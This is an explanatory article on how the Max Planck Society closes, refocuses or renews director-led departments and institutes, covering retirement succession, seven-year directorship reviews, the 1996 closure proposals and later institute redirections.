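# How Director-Led Research Institutes Renew Themselves: Department Closure and External Review in the Max Planck Society

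## Why does an institute built around directors need a way to end research programmes?

The Max Planck Society is a German association that runs more than eighty institutes for basic research, in subjects from astrophysics to art history. Governments fund most of its work, but it is not a state body, and its institutes are separate from universities. Each institute has one or more departments. A department is the staff, budget and rooms that the Society assigns to one director, a senior scientist who decides what the department studies and normally stays until retirement. This arrangement suits research that takes decades, but the funding has no end date at which someone must argue for more, so the Society needs another way to end research programmes.

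The Max Planck Society was founded in 1948 as the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which dated from 1911, according to its brochure *Insight must precede application*. It has depended largely on public money from the start, which the historians Balcar and Renn, in *Das Ringen um die Steuerbarkeit der MPG*, count as one of two main differences from its predecessor.

### The Society and its organs

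On 1 January 2025 the Max Planck Society had 84 institutes and research facilities, five of them abroad, according to its *Facts and Figures*. At the end of 2024 its workforce was 25,740 people, including 3,923 guest scientists and 440 scholarship holders. Those with employment contracts included 6,737 directors, group leaders and other research staff, and 3,481 doctoral candidates. The largest institute, the Max Planck Institute for Multidisciplinary Sciences, has more than 1,000 people, about half of them scientists.

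Every institute belongs to one of three scientific sections. The Biology and Medicine Section covers the life sciences. The Chemistry, Physics and Technology Section runs from astronomy and mathematics to materials and computer science, and the Human Sciences Section covers law, history, art history, psychology and the empirical social sciences. According to the Max Planck Society's outline of its structure, the sections prepare decisions on new directors and on founding or closing institutes and departments, and they set up commissions with outside specialists to do this.

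Under the statutes of the Max Planck Society (2020), five organs govern the association. The Senate is the highest decision-making body. It has 12 to 32 elected members, who serve six-year terms, plus others who sit by virtue of their office. The federal government may send two ministers or undersecretaries, and the states may send three ministers between them. The Senate appoints and removes directors, and it can found or dissolve an institute by a two-thirds majority. It also elects the President, who chairs the Senate and sets the outlines of research policy. The Executive Committee (Verwaltungsrat), which consists of the President, the vice-presidents, the treasurer and a few others, draws up the budget for the Senate to adopt. The General Meeting of all members elects the senators and can amend the statutes. The Scientific Council comprises the three sections, and its members are the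 directors and elected staff scientists from the institutes.

The sections have advisory status, but the Senate may not appoint or remove a director against the relevant section's objection, and it must hear the section before dissolving an institute. Since directors make up much of each section, they have considerable influence over the future of one another's fields. Section members may not vote on appointments or removals at their own institute, but this rule does not cover votes on closing an institute.

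### What a director may decide alone

The Max Planck Society chooses an outstanding scientist first and then builds the institute or department around that person. It calls this the Harnack principle, after Adolf von Harnack, the first president of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. The Society's *Rules for Scientific Advisory Boards and Guidelines for Evaluation* (2023) place this principle at the core of how institutes are founded. A university that needs someone to teach organic chemistry has to look for an organic chemist, but the Society has no curriculum to cover. It can appoint someone whose field barely exists yet, and the new institute or department then works in that field.

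Directors have wide powers. Under Article 28 of the Max Planck Society's statutes, they choose which research to do, in what order and how. They hire and dismiss staff and decide how to spend the money in the approved budget. Where several directors run an institute together, they decide common business by majority vote, and each head of an independent department has the same rights within that department. For instance, the by-laws of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies (MPIfG 2012) divide the institute into research areas that should complement one another, under the joint leadership of its directors.

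According to Research in Germany, a portal that promotes German science abroad, heads of institutes have "complete autonomy" over staff, subject matter and partners. That is close to the truth, but the statutes set limits. A director cannot borrow money, buy land or make commitments beyond the budget, and the Executive Committee can restrict a director's spending powers in individual cases for important reasons. Every year the director reports to the President on the state of the research and plans for it. A member of staff who disagrees with a scientific decision may take the matter to the section or attach a dissenting opinion to that report. Nearly all of these limits concern money, property and conduct, and none requires a director to show that the department's research question is still worth pursuing.

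The Senate generally confers a directorship for a limited period, and a standing commission recommends whether to renew it, under the Max Planck Society's *Ordnung zur Einrichtung einer ständigen Wissenschaftlichen Kommission*. The statutes require any decision on renewal to aim at continuity, in line with the institute's research and organisational needs. Non-renewal removes a scientist from management but does not necessarily end their research, because they remain a Scientific Member of the institute with a right to the opportunity to do independent research.

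### Money that does not expire

Core funding is money that an institute receives for its work as a whole, with no end date. In 2025 the Max Planck Society received €2,212.5 million in core funding, according to its annual accounts (*Jahresabschluss*). The federal government and the states split the basic grant equally, except at the plasma physics institute, where the federal government pays 90%.

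Institutes also win grants from private funders and from public bodies, including the European Union. Project grants came to €344.0 million in 2025, or about 13.5% of core and project funding combined, up from 12.6% the year before. The accounts exclude two institutes that are separate legal entities. The share varies between institutes, and at the plasma physics institute it is about 22%. Some departments therefore already answer to grant reviewers for part of their work. When a grant ends, however, only the work it paid for is at risk, and the department continues.

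A Max Planck department keeps its funding unless someone acts to end it. A scientist with a three-year grant, by contrast, has to persuade reviewers again before it ends. If they are unconvinced or prefer another proposal, the money becomes available for other research without anyone having to declare the project a failure. The Max Planck Society (2019), in a brochure on evaluation, describes the resources of its appointed scientists as "dauerhaft zugesagt", permanently promised, and presents this as the condition for research that they can direct themselves over the long term. If a director took up the post at 45 and left at 67, a laboratory on three-year grants would have had to renew its funding seven times over the same period.

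Core funding probably makes it easier than grant funding does to change direction within one career. A director, unlike a grant holder, has not promised to carry out a particular project, and so can drop an unproductive line of work and start another without asking a funder's permission. But when a director does not want to change, nobody else has a routine occasion to insist.

Whether a department closes also matters to people outside it, because new fields need money. The government partners granted the Society a budget increase of 3% for 2025, but pay rises and higher prices use up part of any such increase. Staff costs alone came to €1,465.8 million that year. A new department of any size is thus likely to depend on posts and money that an older one has given up. If directors served for twenty years on average, only about one department in twenty would fall vacant in a typical year. Vacancies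 can also come in clusters, and they need not come when a new field does. Peter Gruss, a former President, asked in a Max Planck Society booklet how it could find room to appoint promising people when no succession was due. He also asked whether it had the right strategy for institutes that must fill almost all their departments within three to five years.

### Entrenched agendas and hard problems

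An entrenched agenda is a research programme that keeps its resources because of who holds them, after its scientific case has weakened. This excludes a long-running programme that is still the best available use of its money, even if it keeps that money largely because a respected director holds it. The definition also excludes a programme that has lost its scientific promise but that funders everywhere continue to back, since the whole field has then made a mistake and the director's position explains little.

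In a hypothetical case of entrenchment, a department measures the shapes of proteins with a method its director devised, and for ten years laboratories around the world want the results. Then a cheaper technique appears that gives the same shapes in a day instead of a month, and most groups switch to it. The department still trains new doctoral candidates on the old instruments, which a newcomer with the same budget would not build. It keeps publishing at a steady rate because its director knows the method better than anyone and no outside reviewer has to approve another round of the work.

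Another invented department searches for a faint signal from a predicted particle. It has found nothing in fifteen years, but its detector has grown more sensitive at roughly the rate the team forecast, and each empty result has ruled out another group of theories. No rival design does better, and independent physicists would still fund this detector. Continuing the search is therefore justified, even though the protein department has published more.

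A useful test is whether a competent scientist with no stake in the programme would choose to continue it, knowing what the field knows today. If the department already owns expensive equipment, continuing is cheaper than starting afresh would be, and that saving is a legitimate reason to go on. The scientist would also have to judge whether the work is still getting closer to an answer and whether someone else has found a better route. Neither years without a breakthrough nor a steady flow of papers settles those questions. Answering them takes expert knowledge, and the people with the most of it are often the director and the director's own staff, who also have the most to lose from an unfavourable verdict.

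An institute can do serious damage by ending a research programme too early or too late. Max Planck researchers were heavily involved in the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015, a century after Einstein predicted them, and the Max Planck Society credits the discovery to perseverance and international cooperation in its brochure. A strict rule against long programmes without results might well have stopped work of this kind. But the case can't show that perseverance is generally worthwhile, because a brochure leaves out the departments that persevered and found nothing.

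A department may also have to close even though nothing has gone wrong with it. One reason the Max Planck Society gives for closure is that universities have widely taken up the research field. Such a department has succeeded, and its subject no longer needs the special conditions of a Max Planck institute. The Society's *Annual Report 2020* presents such decisions as routine, describing the closure or reorientation of institutes and departments as a "constituent part of the governance process". The corresponding phrase in the *Annual Report 2022* is "new appointments or realigning", which leaves out closure. The change may only reflect an editor's preference. However, a general commitment to renewal is compatible with very few closures, so only the record of decisions can show how often the Society closes institutes or departments.

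The Society relies on two procedures to end or redirect research, as the end of a grant can do elsewhere. When a director retires, the Society decides whether to continue the department in the same field, keep its positions and money but change its field, or close it. While directors are in post, a scientific advisory board (Fachbeirat) of scientists from outside the Society reviews each institute, usually every three years, and recommends changes.

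## What happens to a department when its director retires?

A director's retirement is the main point at which the Max Planck Society reconsiders what a department should study. It can appoint a successor in the same field, give the department's positions and money to someone in a different field, or close the department. The institute normally makes the first proposal. A commission and the relevant section then examine it, and the Senate makes the final decision.

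### The retirement age and the start of planning

Under the Max Planck Society's statutes, directors become emeritus members when they reach a "threshold age". The statutes do not give this age in years, but the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, in *Scientific Members and Emeriti*, equates it with the statutory retirement age. Germany is raising that age in steps from 65 to 67, which applies to people born in 1964 or later. The Society's statutes do not provide for extensions, so any extension would have to rest on employment law or the director's contract. Emeritus members may still attend their section's meetings and advise it, but they cannot vote there.

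Everyone involved knows roughly when a director will retire, so planning can start years ahead. According to Balcar and Renn, the Senate adopted new appointment rules in November 2000 that require more foresight. (Renn is a Max Planck director, and the closure of his former department is discussed below.) An early start helps because the process has many steps. A commission must find a candidate, outside specialists must give written opinions, and the section must vote. The Senate, which met only two or three times a year in the 1950s, has usually considered each appointment in two readings since 1963. The President then negotiates with the candidate, who may refuse.

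Balcar and Renn describe the procedure as complicated and slow, and report that the Society has sometimes lost the person it wanted as a result. They still defend the care the Society takes over each appointment. Directors stay for about twenty years, since the Society mostly appoints experienced scientists, so a bad choice has lasting consequences.

### Who proposes the future field

Retiring directors once had a large say in who succeeded them. Under the statutes of 1948, each institute had the right to appoint its own director. Most directors looked for a successor who would continue their life's work. Balcar and Renn write that most of them knew this seldom led to anything new, except when the succession was their own. At a section meeting in 1959, the biochemist Otto Warburg asked sarcastically whether everyone who had observed fleas had to have a successor.

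The statutes of 1964 gave the sections a formal role in advising the Senate on appointments. Two years later the Scientific Council adopted a rule that became known as the Lex Heisenberg, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. It took away retiring directors' votes on their own succession and required the Society to consider each time whether to continue the unit, close it or move it out of the Society. Directors' habits changed more slowly, and in the late 1960s Heisenberg himself and the historian Hermann Heimpel still tried to choose their successors.

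By the mid-1990s a large majority of directors opposed continuing departments automatically. In a debate in the Scientific Council, they asked that anyone who wanted to continue a department should have to give special reasons, which would have reversed the burden of proof. The rules of November 2000 are more neutral. The institute, with support from its section, must first set out whether to close the department, fill the post again or use the appointment to change direction. The section is also supposed to work out alternatives to the institute's proposal, including other candidates.

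The first proposal thus comes from the institute's remaining directors, who know the subject well. They will work beside the newcomer for years and may want someone whose research complements their own. They have little reason to propose closing the department, because their institute would lose positions. Unless the section takes its duty seriously and does more than comment on the institute's plan, the Senate will not hear of other options, and the remaining directors will have chosen the field themselves.

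The Society used to rely on private enquiries and neither advertised posts nor accepted formal applications. Since a change in 1993, institutes can develop their proposals jointly with a commission, and can ask for nominations or advertise the post. The rules of 2000 added symposia and search conferences, where the section can hear several possible candidates. A commission that knows only its own members' contacts is likely to find people who resemble the retiring director, so a wider search can affect the choice of field as well as person.

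In June 1992 the Senate introduced a comparative review of resources, which the Society's headquarters prepares and which takes effect through the budget. A new director therefore may not receive exactly the same resources as the previous one.

### How the sections differ

The same procedure has led to quite different results in the three sections. In the Chemistry, Physics and Technology Section, Balcar and Renn found several large groups of institutes, in fields such as nuclear physics, astrophysics and materials science, that kept one another in check. Their members shared the theories and methods of modern physics, and most successions happened without serious conflict, even when a department changed its field.

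Biologists fought much harder over posts. From the late 1950s, cell and molecular biology expanded rapidly in the Biology and Medicine Section, and its researchers competed with scientists who studied animal behaviour, clinical medicine or agriculture. Each side sometimes denied that the other's work was science. Behavioural research became marginal, and agricultural and clinical research almost disappeared from the Society.

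Existing fields were especially well protected in the Human Sciences Section, where lawyers were so dominant that the historian Jasper Kunstreich called them "the faculty in the section". The lawyers had designed their departments to complement one another, so each retirement left a gap that they wanted to fill with someone similar.

Whether a director's retirement leads to change has depended heavily on who sits in the section. The biologists' record shows that a section can push out whole lines of research, but a field may be pushed out because rival fields have more votes. The lawyers' preference for continuity does not prove that their departments were entrenched, since legal research may need a specialist in each area.

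Central bodies have sometimes overruled these preferences. In the 1970s, when the Society's budget had stopped growing in real terms, a Senate committee on research policy intervened in appointments to move money between fields. Its members included the heads of the French and British research councils. The committee helped the Society set up clinical research groups, which Balcar and Renn think the molecular biologists would otherwise have blocked. After Heinz Staab became President in 1984, the committee lost influence and appointments again followed the usual pattern.

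### Perspective commissions

Until 1999, the Society guided its choice of research subjects only through commissions that dealt with particular institutes or appointments. That year, an international commission reviewed the whole Society in a review known as the system evaluation. Peter Gruss, then President, told the Scientific Council in February 2009 that all three sections had since set up perspective commissions, according to a Max Planck Society booklet of his speeches. A perspective commission considers an institute's plans alongside those of the rest of its section, assesses which new subjects are feasible, and tries to prevent two institutes from doing the same work.

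Suppose a director who specialises in the biology of ageing retires, and the institute finds an excellent replacement in the same field. A commission that looks only at this institute may see no reason to object. A perspective commission might point out that another institute has just appointed two people to study ageing, and that nobody in the section works on a promising new method for tracing how cells develop. This would weaken the case for appointing another specialist in ageing, even though the candidate is just as good.

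Gruss said that the commissions' tasks and depth of analysis varied by section. He added that a commission looking at its own section often loses sight of the Society as a whole. A Perspective Council, made up of elected representatives from across the Society, is meant to correct this.

Balcar and Renn date the perspective commissions to 1997, two years before the system evaluation. Both accounts can be correct if some sections set up commissions early and the others followed. They write that the commissions grew out of informal circles in which influential members had prepared section meetings, and that the commissions gave the central organisation more influence over appointments. However, each section elects its own commission. The commission's members can compare more departments than a single institute can, but they may share the section's view of which subjects matter.

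### Who decides

The Senate makes the appointment, but the commission's and the section's votes have usually largely settled the matter by then. Balcar and Renn report that the Senate has ignored or overruled those votes only in exceptional cases. The Senate has traditionally received one name, whereas a German university would draw up a ranked list of candidates. If the Senate refused that person, the commission would have to start again.

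Once the Senate has agreed to make an offer, the President negotiates the terms. An appointment also depends on whether money is available, and in that sense the federal and state governments have the final say.

The Senate also decides on closures, and the statutes set a higher bar for dissolving an independent department than for appointing its next head. Dissolving a department requires a two-thirds majority, as does dissolving a whole institute. The section must also inform the institute's scientists of the plan in good time and let them give their views during the main stages of the discussion. The scientists have a right to be heard before an appointment as well. The two-thirds requirement protects people from a hasty closure, but it also lets a minority of senators block a closure.

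### Gruss's three questions

On 14 February 2008 Gruss told the Scientific Council that at every retirement the Society must ask whether the research field is still innovative enough, whether it fits the way the institute is developing, and whether outstanding scientists are available. He added that the Society could not simply close an institute once all its directors had retired, but that it did have to question each department's subject seriously.

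His reason was partly financial. He said that for three decades the Society had struggled to fund new institutes from ordinary budget increases, except during its expansion into eastern Germany after reunification.

The answers to these questions don't always determine which of the three outcomes to choose. If all the answers are yes, a successor in the same field is the obvious choice. If the field is no longer innovative, the Society can refocus the department or close it, depending on whether the institute has a better use for the positions than anyone else. If the field is still lively but the institute's other departments have moved away from it, the work might do better at a university or another Max Planck institute.

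The protein-measuring department in the invented example earlier would probably fail on innovation, and the one searching for a predicted particle would pass. But the Society might still end the particle search, though the programme was sound, if the only two physicists capable of leading it turned down the post.

A commission may also mistake a strong candidate for proof that the field is still innovative. A declining field can have excellent scientists for a long time, because people who trained when it was flourishing are still working, so a strong candidate is weak evidence that the field deserves another twenty years.

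The Harnack principle makes planning a succession harder, since the Society is supposed to look for the best person before it settles on a subject. In 2009 Gruss asked the Scientific Council whether the Society had struck the right balance between people and topics. He warned that anyone who searched only by topic might settle for the second-best scientist. In practice a commission has to consider both. It may start out planning to replace a specialist with another in the same field, then find a better candidate in a different one. By the Society's count, most new directors work outside their predecessor's field.

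Reconsidering a department's field when its director retires doesn't help if the field declines early in the director's tenure. If a cheaper way of measuring proteins appears when the director is 52, the Society may have to wait fifteen years before it decides whether to continue the department's work.

### The seven-year limit

On paper, a directorship can end before the director retires. Under the Max Planck Society's *Rules of Procedure for the Assignment of Directorship* (1974), a directorship is the right and duty to manage a department or an institute. The Senate should appoint directors for seven years at a time, and it needs good grounds for any exception. A scientist who became a director at 45 and retired at 67 would come up for renewal at 52, 59 and 66.

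The 1974 rules put the decision on renewal in the hands of the Executive Committee, in these steps:

1. At least a year before the term ends, the vice-president responsible for the section reports to the Executive Committee that the directorship is due for renewal.
2. If there are no signs that call for closer investigation, the committee renews the directorship for another seven years.
3. If the committee decides to investigate, it asks a standing scientific commission for a recommendation, with reasons, within three months.
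4. The committee decides at least six months before the term ends.

Most directors would therefore never face an investigation. They do not have to apply for renewal or present a plan for the next seven years. The rules also do not define the signs that would justify a closer look, so the Executive Committee has wide discretion. A damning outside review or a serious management failure might qualify, but a merely ageing research field would be easy to overlook.

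If there is an investigation, five people carry it out: a chair, two members of the director's section and one from each of the other two sections. None may belong to the director's institute. They can demand any information they need, should consult outside specialists where necessary, and must give the director a hearing as early as possible. The whole process is confidential.

At this stage, too, the rules favour renewal. If the commission recommends it, the Executive Committee should agree, unless the director has asked to stop. If the commission recommends against renewal, the committee must hear the director before it decides, and it may still renew. A director who is refused renewal may ask for written reasons and has four weeks to appeal to the Senate, where members of the Executive Committee take no part in the decision.

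The former director keeps a position with "the necessary work resources" and may continue doing independent research. The Executive Committee sets the amount of these resources after hearing from the commission, in agreement with the institute's management and the former director. Even a successful non-renewal might therefore release only part of a department's money for other research.

The rules are still in force. The Senate last amended them on 22 June 2023 and kept the time limit on directorships (Max Planck Society, *Verfahrensordnung zur Übertragung von Leitungsfunktionen*, 2023). The Society's 2023 rules for the standing commission keep its membership at five for each case and add two permanent guests, the equal opportunities officer and a representative of the scientific staff.

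No case of non-renewal appears to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because the commission works in confidence. A director who expects not to be renewed can also ask the Executive Committee to end the appointment, and outsiders would probably take this for an ordinary resignation. But because the procedure renews directors by default, it is unlikely to remove many just because their field has become less promising. When that happens to a field, the Society still depends mainly on the director retiring or choosing to leave.

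### Two institutes in Berlin

Jürgen Renn founded a department at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in 1994. It studied how systems of knowledge change over long periods, and its work included the history of physics, digital methods for the humanities and large public exhibitions. According to the institute's *Closure of the Department "Structural Changes in Systems of Knowledge"* (2025), the Society appointed Renn founding director of the new Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology in Jena in June 2022, and he led the Berlin department until 2023. Etienne Benson, who directs another department at the Berlin institute, was the department's acting head for its last year, with help from the research group leader Matteo Valleriani. The department closed on 31 December 2024, about two and a half years after the Jena appointment.

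This department closed after its director moved, so the case differs from an ordinary retirement. The institute praised the department's research as groundbreaking and did not suggest that the subject was exhausted. The Jena institute grew out of more than a decade of work in Berlin, and Renn continues part of that work in Jena, studying how knowledge has developed in relation to humanity's growing effect on the planet. The closure therefore does not prove that the Society abandons old subjects.

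The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, also in Berlin, offers a longer record. It calls its large units research centres, and each had its own director. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concluded Areas* lists five that have ended:

| Research centre | Director | Years | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and Socialisation | Wolfgang Edelstein | 1981–1997 | 16 years |
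| Sociology and the Study of the Life Course | Karl Ulrich Mayer | 1983–2005 | 22 years |
| Educational Research | Jürgen Baumert | 1996–2010 | 14 years |
| Adaptive Behavior and Cognition | Gerd Gigerenzer | 1997–2017 | 20 years |
| History of Emotions | Ute Frevert | 2008–2024 | 16 years |

The centres lasted 14 to 22 years, just under 18 on average. Four ended when the director retired or became emeritus, and the institute gives no reason for the end of Mayer's. Over this period the institute took up subjects as different as how people make decisions under uncertainty and whether emotions have a history.

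Some of these centres may have been refocused rather than closed. Gigerenzer's centre opened in the year that Edelstein's ended, and Frevert's opened about three years after Mayer's ended. The old centres' positions and money could have passed to the new ones under a different name and subject, but the dates alone cannot establish that. The list also includes only centres that have ended, so it would leave out any that a successor had kept going.

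## How often are departments closed and institutes redirected?

The Max Planck Society appoints new directors every year, but it closes few departments and seldom changes the subject of a whole institute. Two rounds of closures, in 1996–97 and the early 2000s, began because the Society was short of money.

### Closures and appointments

In the early 2000s the Society decided to close 12 of its roughly 270 departments by 2007. It wanted to remove a budget deficit over the medium term and make room for new research, according to its *Bis 2007 werden zwölf von 270 Institutsabteilungen geschlossen*. The Senate adopted the programme in Hamburg on 5 June, probably in 2003.

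Twelve departments are about 4.4% of 270. If the programme ran for four years, the Society closed about three departments a year under it, or just over 1%. The total rate for those years may have been higher, because the Society could also close departments outside the programme.

Comparing closures with vacancies is more informative. If about one department in twenty falls vacant each year, 270 departments produce 13 or 14 vacancies a year, or about 54 in four years. Twelve closures would be a little over a fifth of those vacancies. Even while cutting its budget, the Society would have kept nearly four in five of the departments that fell vacant, whether in the same field or a new one.

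Appointments are much more common than closures. The Society appointed 204 directors between July 2002 and May 2014, according to its booklet of Gruss's speeches. That is about 17 a year, or one per department every 16 years.

This estimate is rough because some of the 204 directors headed new departments rather than replacing anyone. The booklet shows 23 directors at nine institutes founded in this period. Without them, the figure falls to about 15 appointments a year, or one per department every 18 years, which is close to the average life of the research centres at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. But a few of the 23 may have become directors before July 2002, and the number of departments changed over the period. The count also omits departments that closed when a director left and nobody was appointed to the post.

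The booklet also reports that 80% of new directors work outside their predecessor's field. How much change this represents depends on how narrowly one defines a field. For example, replacing a specialist in one group of plants with a specialist in another might count as change or as continuity.

The Society made 38 appointments between 2021 and 2023, or just under 13 a year, according to *Pakt für Forschung und Innovation* (2024), its progress report on its agreement with the federal and state governments. Twenty of them (53%) changed the Society's research profile, compared with an agreed target of 40%. The 53% and the earlier 80% measure different things, so the lower figure is not evidence that the Society has become more cautious. A new director can work in a different field from their predecessor without changing the Society's profile, if another Max Planck institute already covers that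 field.

Turnover will probably rise. Many of the Society's roughly 300 Scientific Members will retire by 2030, and the Society plans to use these retirements to establish new fields and refocus departments or whole institutes. At 13 appointments a year, replacing all 300 would take about 23 years. Unless the Society appoints members faster, it will have to leave posts empty or close departments.

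### Changes to whole institutes

Gruss's booklet also lists 16 institutes that changed their name, structure or subject between 2004 and 2014. It describes these changes in several ways:

| Type of change | Institutes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realignment | 7 | Metals research became intelligent systems |
| Broader subject | 4 | Immunobiology added epigenetics |
| Narrower subject | 1 | Aeronomy became solar system research |
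| Merger | 1 | Two psychology institutes became one for cognitive and brain sciences |
| Restructuring | 1 | Neurological research in Cologne |
| Independence for part of an institute | 2 | Tax law separated from intellectual property law |

Seven realignments among about 80 institutes over 12 years come to less than 1% of institutes a year. Some of the realignments were fairly small. The institute for breeding research in Cologne became an institute for plant breeding research, a much smaller change than the metals institute's move to intelligent systems.

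A change of name is an imperfect sign of a change of subject. An institute can change its name after only a modest adjustment to its research, or keep its name through a gradual transformation. For example, if an institute with four departments appoints a new director in a different field every five years, it may study entirely different things after twenty years under the same name.

The Society has continued to reorganise existing institutes since then. Its progress report for 2021 to 2023 lists three examples: an institute for multidisciplinary sciences in Göttingen, one for geoanthropology in Jena, and one for biological intelligence at Martinsried, near Munich.

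### The closure proposals of 1996

In October 1996 the Society's President, Hubert Markl, proposed closing four institutes at once. In *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft im Prozess der deutschen Vereinigung 1989–2002*, the historian Mitchell Ash (2023) uses Senate minutes and internal letters to show how the leadership chose the institutes and why it got only part of what it wanted.

The immediate cause was a federal savings programme that required the Society to give up posts permanently. The Society's budget was still growing by 5% a year, but the increase was for new institutes in eastern Germany, so the cuts fell on the west. Markl's predecessor, Hans Zacher, calculated that the Society would lose 765 posts, or 11% of the total, if the programme ran until 2000.

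The Society had planned to save money by closing departments as their directors retired, and to choose which ones to close after evaluating every institute. When the government announced that it would extend the programme, the leadership concluded that it had to choose before any evaluation. Zacher warned the research minister, Jürgen Rüttgers, that closures chosen this way would no longer have a scientific basis.

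The Senate began in June 1996 with the institute for cell biology in Ladenburg, near Heidelberg. One of its two directors had died, and the Society had not found a successor in his field. The Senate closed his department immediately but let the other director, Peter Traub, continue until his retirement in 2003, when the institute would also close. A senator from industry asked why the Society did not close the whole institute at once. Zacher replied that the Society had contractual obligations to Traub.

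Meanwhile, officials at the Society's headquarters drew up lists of other candidates for closure. One official reviewed 18 institutes and other facilities whose directors would soon leave. By October the leadership had ten criteria, which it could weigh differently in each case. They included upcoming retirements, difficulty in finding successors, and whether others already did similar research. Scientific quality had only a limited role, although the criteria ruled out closing a promising and highly productive institute with good reviews. The leadership left the institute for meteorology in Hamburg off the list, despite upcoming retirements there, because of regional politics and the institute's importance for climate research.

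On 21 October the Society announced its plans. They covered these four institutes, as well as individual departments elsewhere:

| Institute | Posts to save | When directors were due to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Tübingen | 62 | Two of four in 2003 and 2004 | Closed in stages |
| Behavioural physiology, Seewiesen | 74 | Wolfgang Wickler in 1999 | Closed in 1999, but its bird research continued |
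| Aeronomy, Katlenburg-Lindau | 85 | Two of four in 1997 and 1998 | Partly closed |
| History, Göttingen | 36 | Both, but not for at least eight years | Survived with ten fewer posts |

The institute for history was an odd choice, since it was small and its directors would not retire soon. Ash suggests that the leadership included it partly because universities could do similar work and partly so that each of the three sections would lose something. The Society said publicly that neither poor research nor a lack of prospects was the reason for any closure. At a Senate meeting the following March, Hans Zehetmair, a Bavarian minister, objected that the Society should also be honest enough to say when an institute's best days were over.

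Protests began almost immediately. More than 600 people joined a demonstration in Göttingen in November, and the parliament of Lower Saxony, where two of the institutes were located, voted unanimously against closing them. The state's premier, Gerhard Schröder, threatened to withdraw his support for the Society's annual budget increases. Erwin Teufel, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, also threatened to stop supporting the Society. Most press coverage and public statements were about jobs and the regional economy, with little about the research.

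Markl had expected some of this and hoped to use it. He told *Nature* that the institutes' best chance of survival was for politicians to exempt the Society from the savings programme. The announcement was therefore partly a negotiating tactic, and the later retreats do not prove that the Society cannot close an institute. By May 1997 the Society had cut 345 posts against a target of 520. It did not get the exemption, but in November 1997 the government granted it more flexible budget rules, which let the Society spread the return of posts over several years.

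### How the four proposals ended

The three sections reacted differently to the proposals. The Human Sciences Section unanimously rejected the closure of the institute for history and found savings among its own institutes instead. Markl had already indicated that he would accept such an exchange. The Senate never voted to close the institute.

In *Geistes- und sozialwissenschaftliche Max-Planck-Institute 1948–2002/2005* (2022), the historian Beatrice Fromm attributes the rescue to an international campaign that the institute started. Ash gives more weight to the section's offer of alternative savings. His explanation is better documented because he traces the offer and Markl's response through the minutes, but the campaign may have made the section more determined.

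The Biology and Medicine Section accepted both closures in its field. In Tübingen, a commission the section had set up considered closures unavoidable and refused to discuss whether other institutes should close instead. Wickler, the director at Seewiesen, fought closure harder. His institute was famous for the work of Konrad Lorenz, a pioneer of animal behaviour research, but critics said it had no convincing plan. Wickler pointed out that the institute's scientific advisory board had found the plan convincing, and asked who had found it unconvincing.

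The section strongly urged the Society to keep the bird research at Andechs and Radolfzell, though it did not defend the institute as a whole. The Senate closed the institute when Wickler retired in 1999 and let the bird researchers continue. In 2004 the Society founded an institute for ornithology, with sites at Radolfzell and at Seewiesen, where the closed institute had been.

The institute for aeronomy originally specialised in the upper atmosphere, but by 1996 it also built instruments for space missions. Markl wanted to transfer part of it to the DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre. The Chemistry, Physics and Technology Section objected that the DLR was good at technology but unsuited to basic research. Its members also argued that Rosetta, a planned European mission to a comet, would fail without the institute. The DLR then said it could not guarantee suitable conditions for the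 remaining scientists.

The protesters kept the institute in the Society, but it still lost almost half its posts, leaving it with 90. This was roughly the cut Markl had proposed. In 2004 it became the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, with a narrower subject. Younger scientists at the institute had told Markl in 1996 that its future lay in solar system research.

### Göttingen

The institute for history had gained only a few years. Its two directors, Otto Gerhard Oexle and Hartmut Lehmann, were both due to retire in 2004. In 2002 the institute drew up a plan to reorganise its work around comparative cultural history. According to Fromm, a commission of the Human Sciences Section tried several times to appoint successors but failed. From 2004 the institute had only an acting head.

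In February 2006 the section began to discuss ending both departments, and on 24 March the Senate closed them. The Max Planck Society praised the institute's reputation but said it had been unable to find historians of international standing to replace Oexle and Lehmann. Ash's explanation is that those involved could not agree on a plan for the institute's future. These explanations could both be true, since a strong candidate is unlikely to accept a post at an institute whose direction is in dispute.

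The institute stayed open, and in 2007 it became an institute for the study of religious and ethnic diversity. It was led by the social anthropologist Steven Vertovec and by Peter van der Veer, who studied religious diversity. The Society pointed out that it still had four other institutes that worked on the history of art, science and law, but none of them had general history as its subject.

The new subject lasted 19 years. By 2025 three directors' posts were vacant, and the Society decided to focus the institute on inequality, conflict and the transformation of democracy. The sociologist Steffen Mau joined in October 2025 and the political scientist Ursula Daxecker in January 2026, both part-time at first, according to the Max Planck Society's *Expanding research on inequality and conflict*. By March 2026 the Senate had renamed the institute the Max Planck Institute for Political and Social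 Sciences. The Society was still negotiating with candidates for the remaining posts.

Both changes of subject in Göttingen followed the departure of a generation of directors. The gap before the 2006 change was damaging because the institute had no permanent leadership for about two years while the section looked for historians. The later change seems to have gone more smoothly, perhaps because the Society was willing to choose a new direction before filling every post.

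### Jena and Stuttgart

The institute in Jena has had three subjects in a much shorter time. The Society founded it to study economic systems during its expansion into eastern Germany after reunification. It later became an institute for economics, and in 2014 the Society turned it into one that combined history with the natural sciences. The new directors included Johannes Krause, who studies ancient DNA, and Russell Gray, who works on the evolution of languages and cultures. Gruss's booklet records the change without giving a reason.

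Eight years later the institute changed again. Its new subject, geoanthropology, is the study of how human-made systems, such as cities and food production, interact with the rest of the planet. The stages of the decision appear in the Max Planck Society's *Renaming of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History* (2022):

1. In 2018 researchers developed an initial concept for an institute of geoanthropology.
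2. In 2019 the Society set up a committee with members from all three sections to examine whether the concept was sound and whether it could attract excellent scientists.
3. In October 2020 all three sections approved a version that was largely the work of Jürgen Renn, who still led his Berlin department.
4. A separate commission, set up by the President, helped to find a location.
5. In June 2022 the Society announced that the Senate had renamed the Jena institute.

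Unusually for a redirection, the committee chose a subject first and then looked for a suitable home, rather than starting with a vacant department in Jena and deciding what to do with it. Jena had two other Max Planck institutes with related research, and the state of Thuringia agreed to help pay for the conversion. The archaeologists already at the institute were to form its first experimental groups, so the Society did not need an entirely new staff.

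Four years passed between the concept and the new name. This is faster than waiting for a director to complete a twenty-year term, but slow for a subject that already had a written plan and a well-known advocate. Needing approval from three sections instead of one probably made it take longer.

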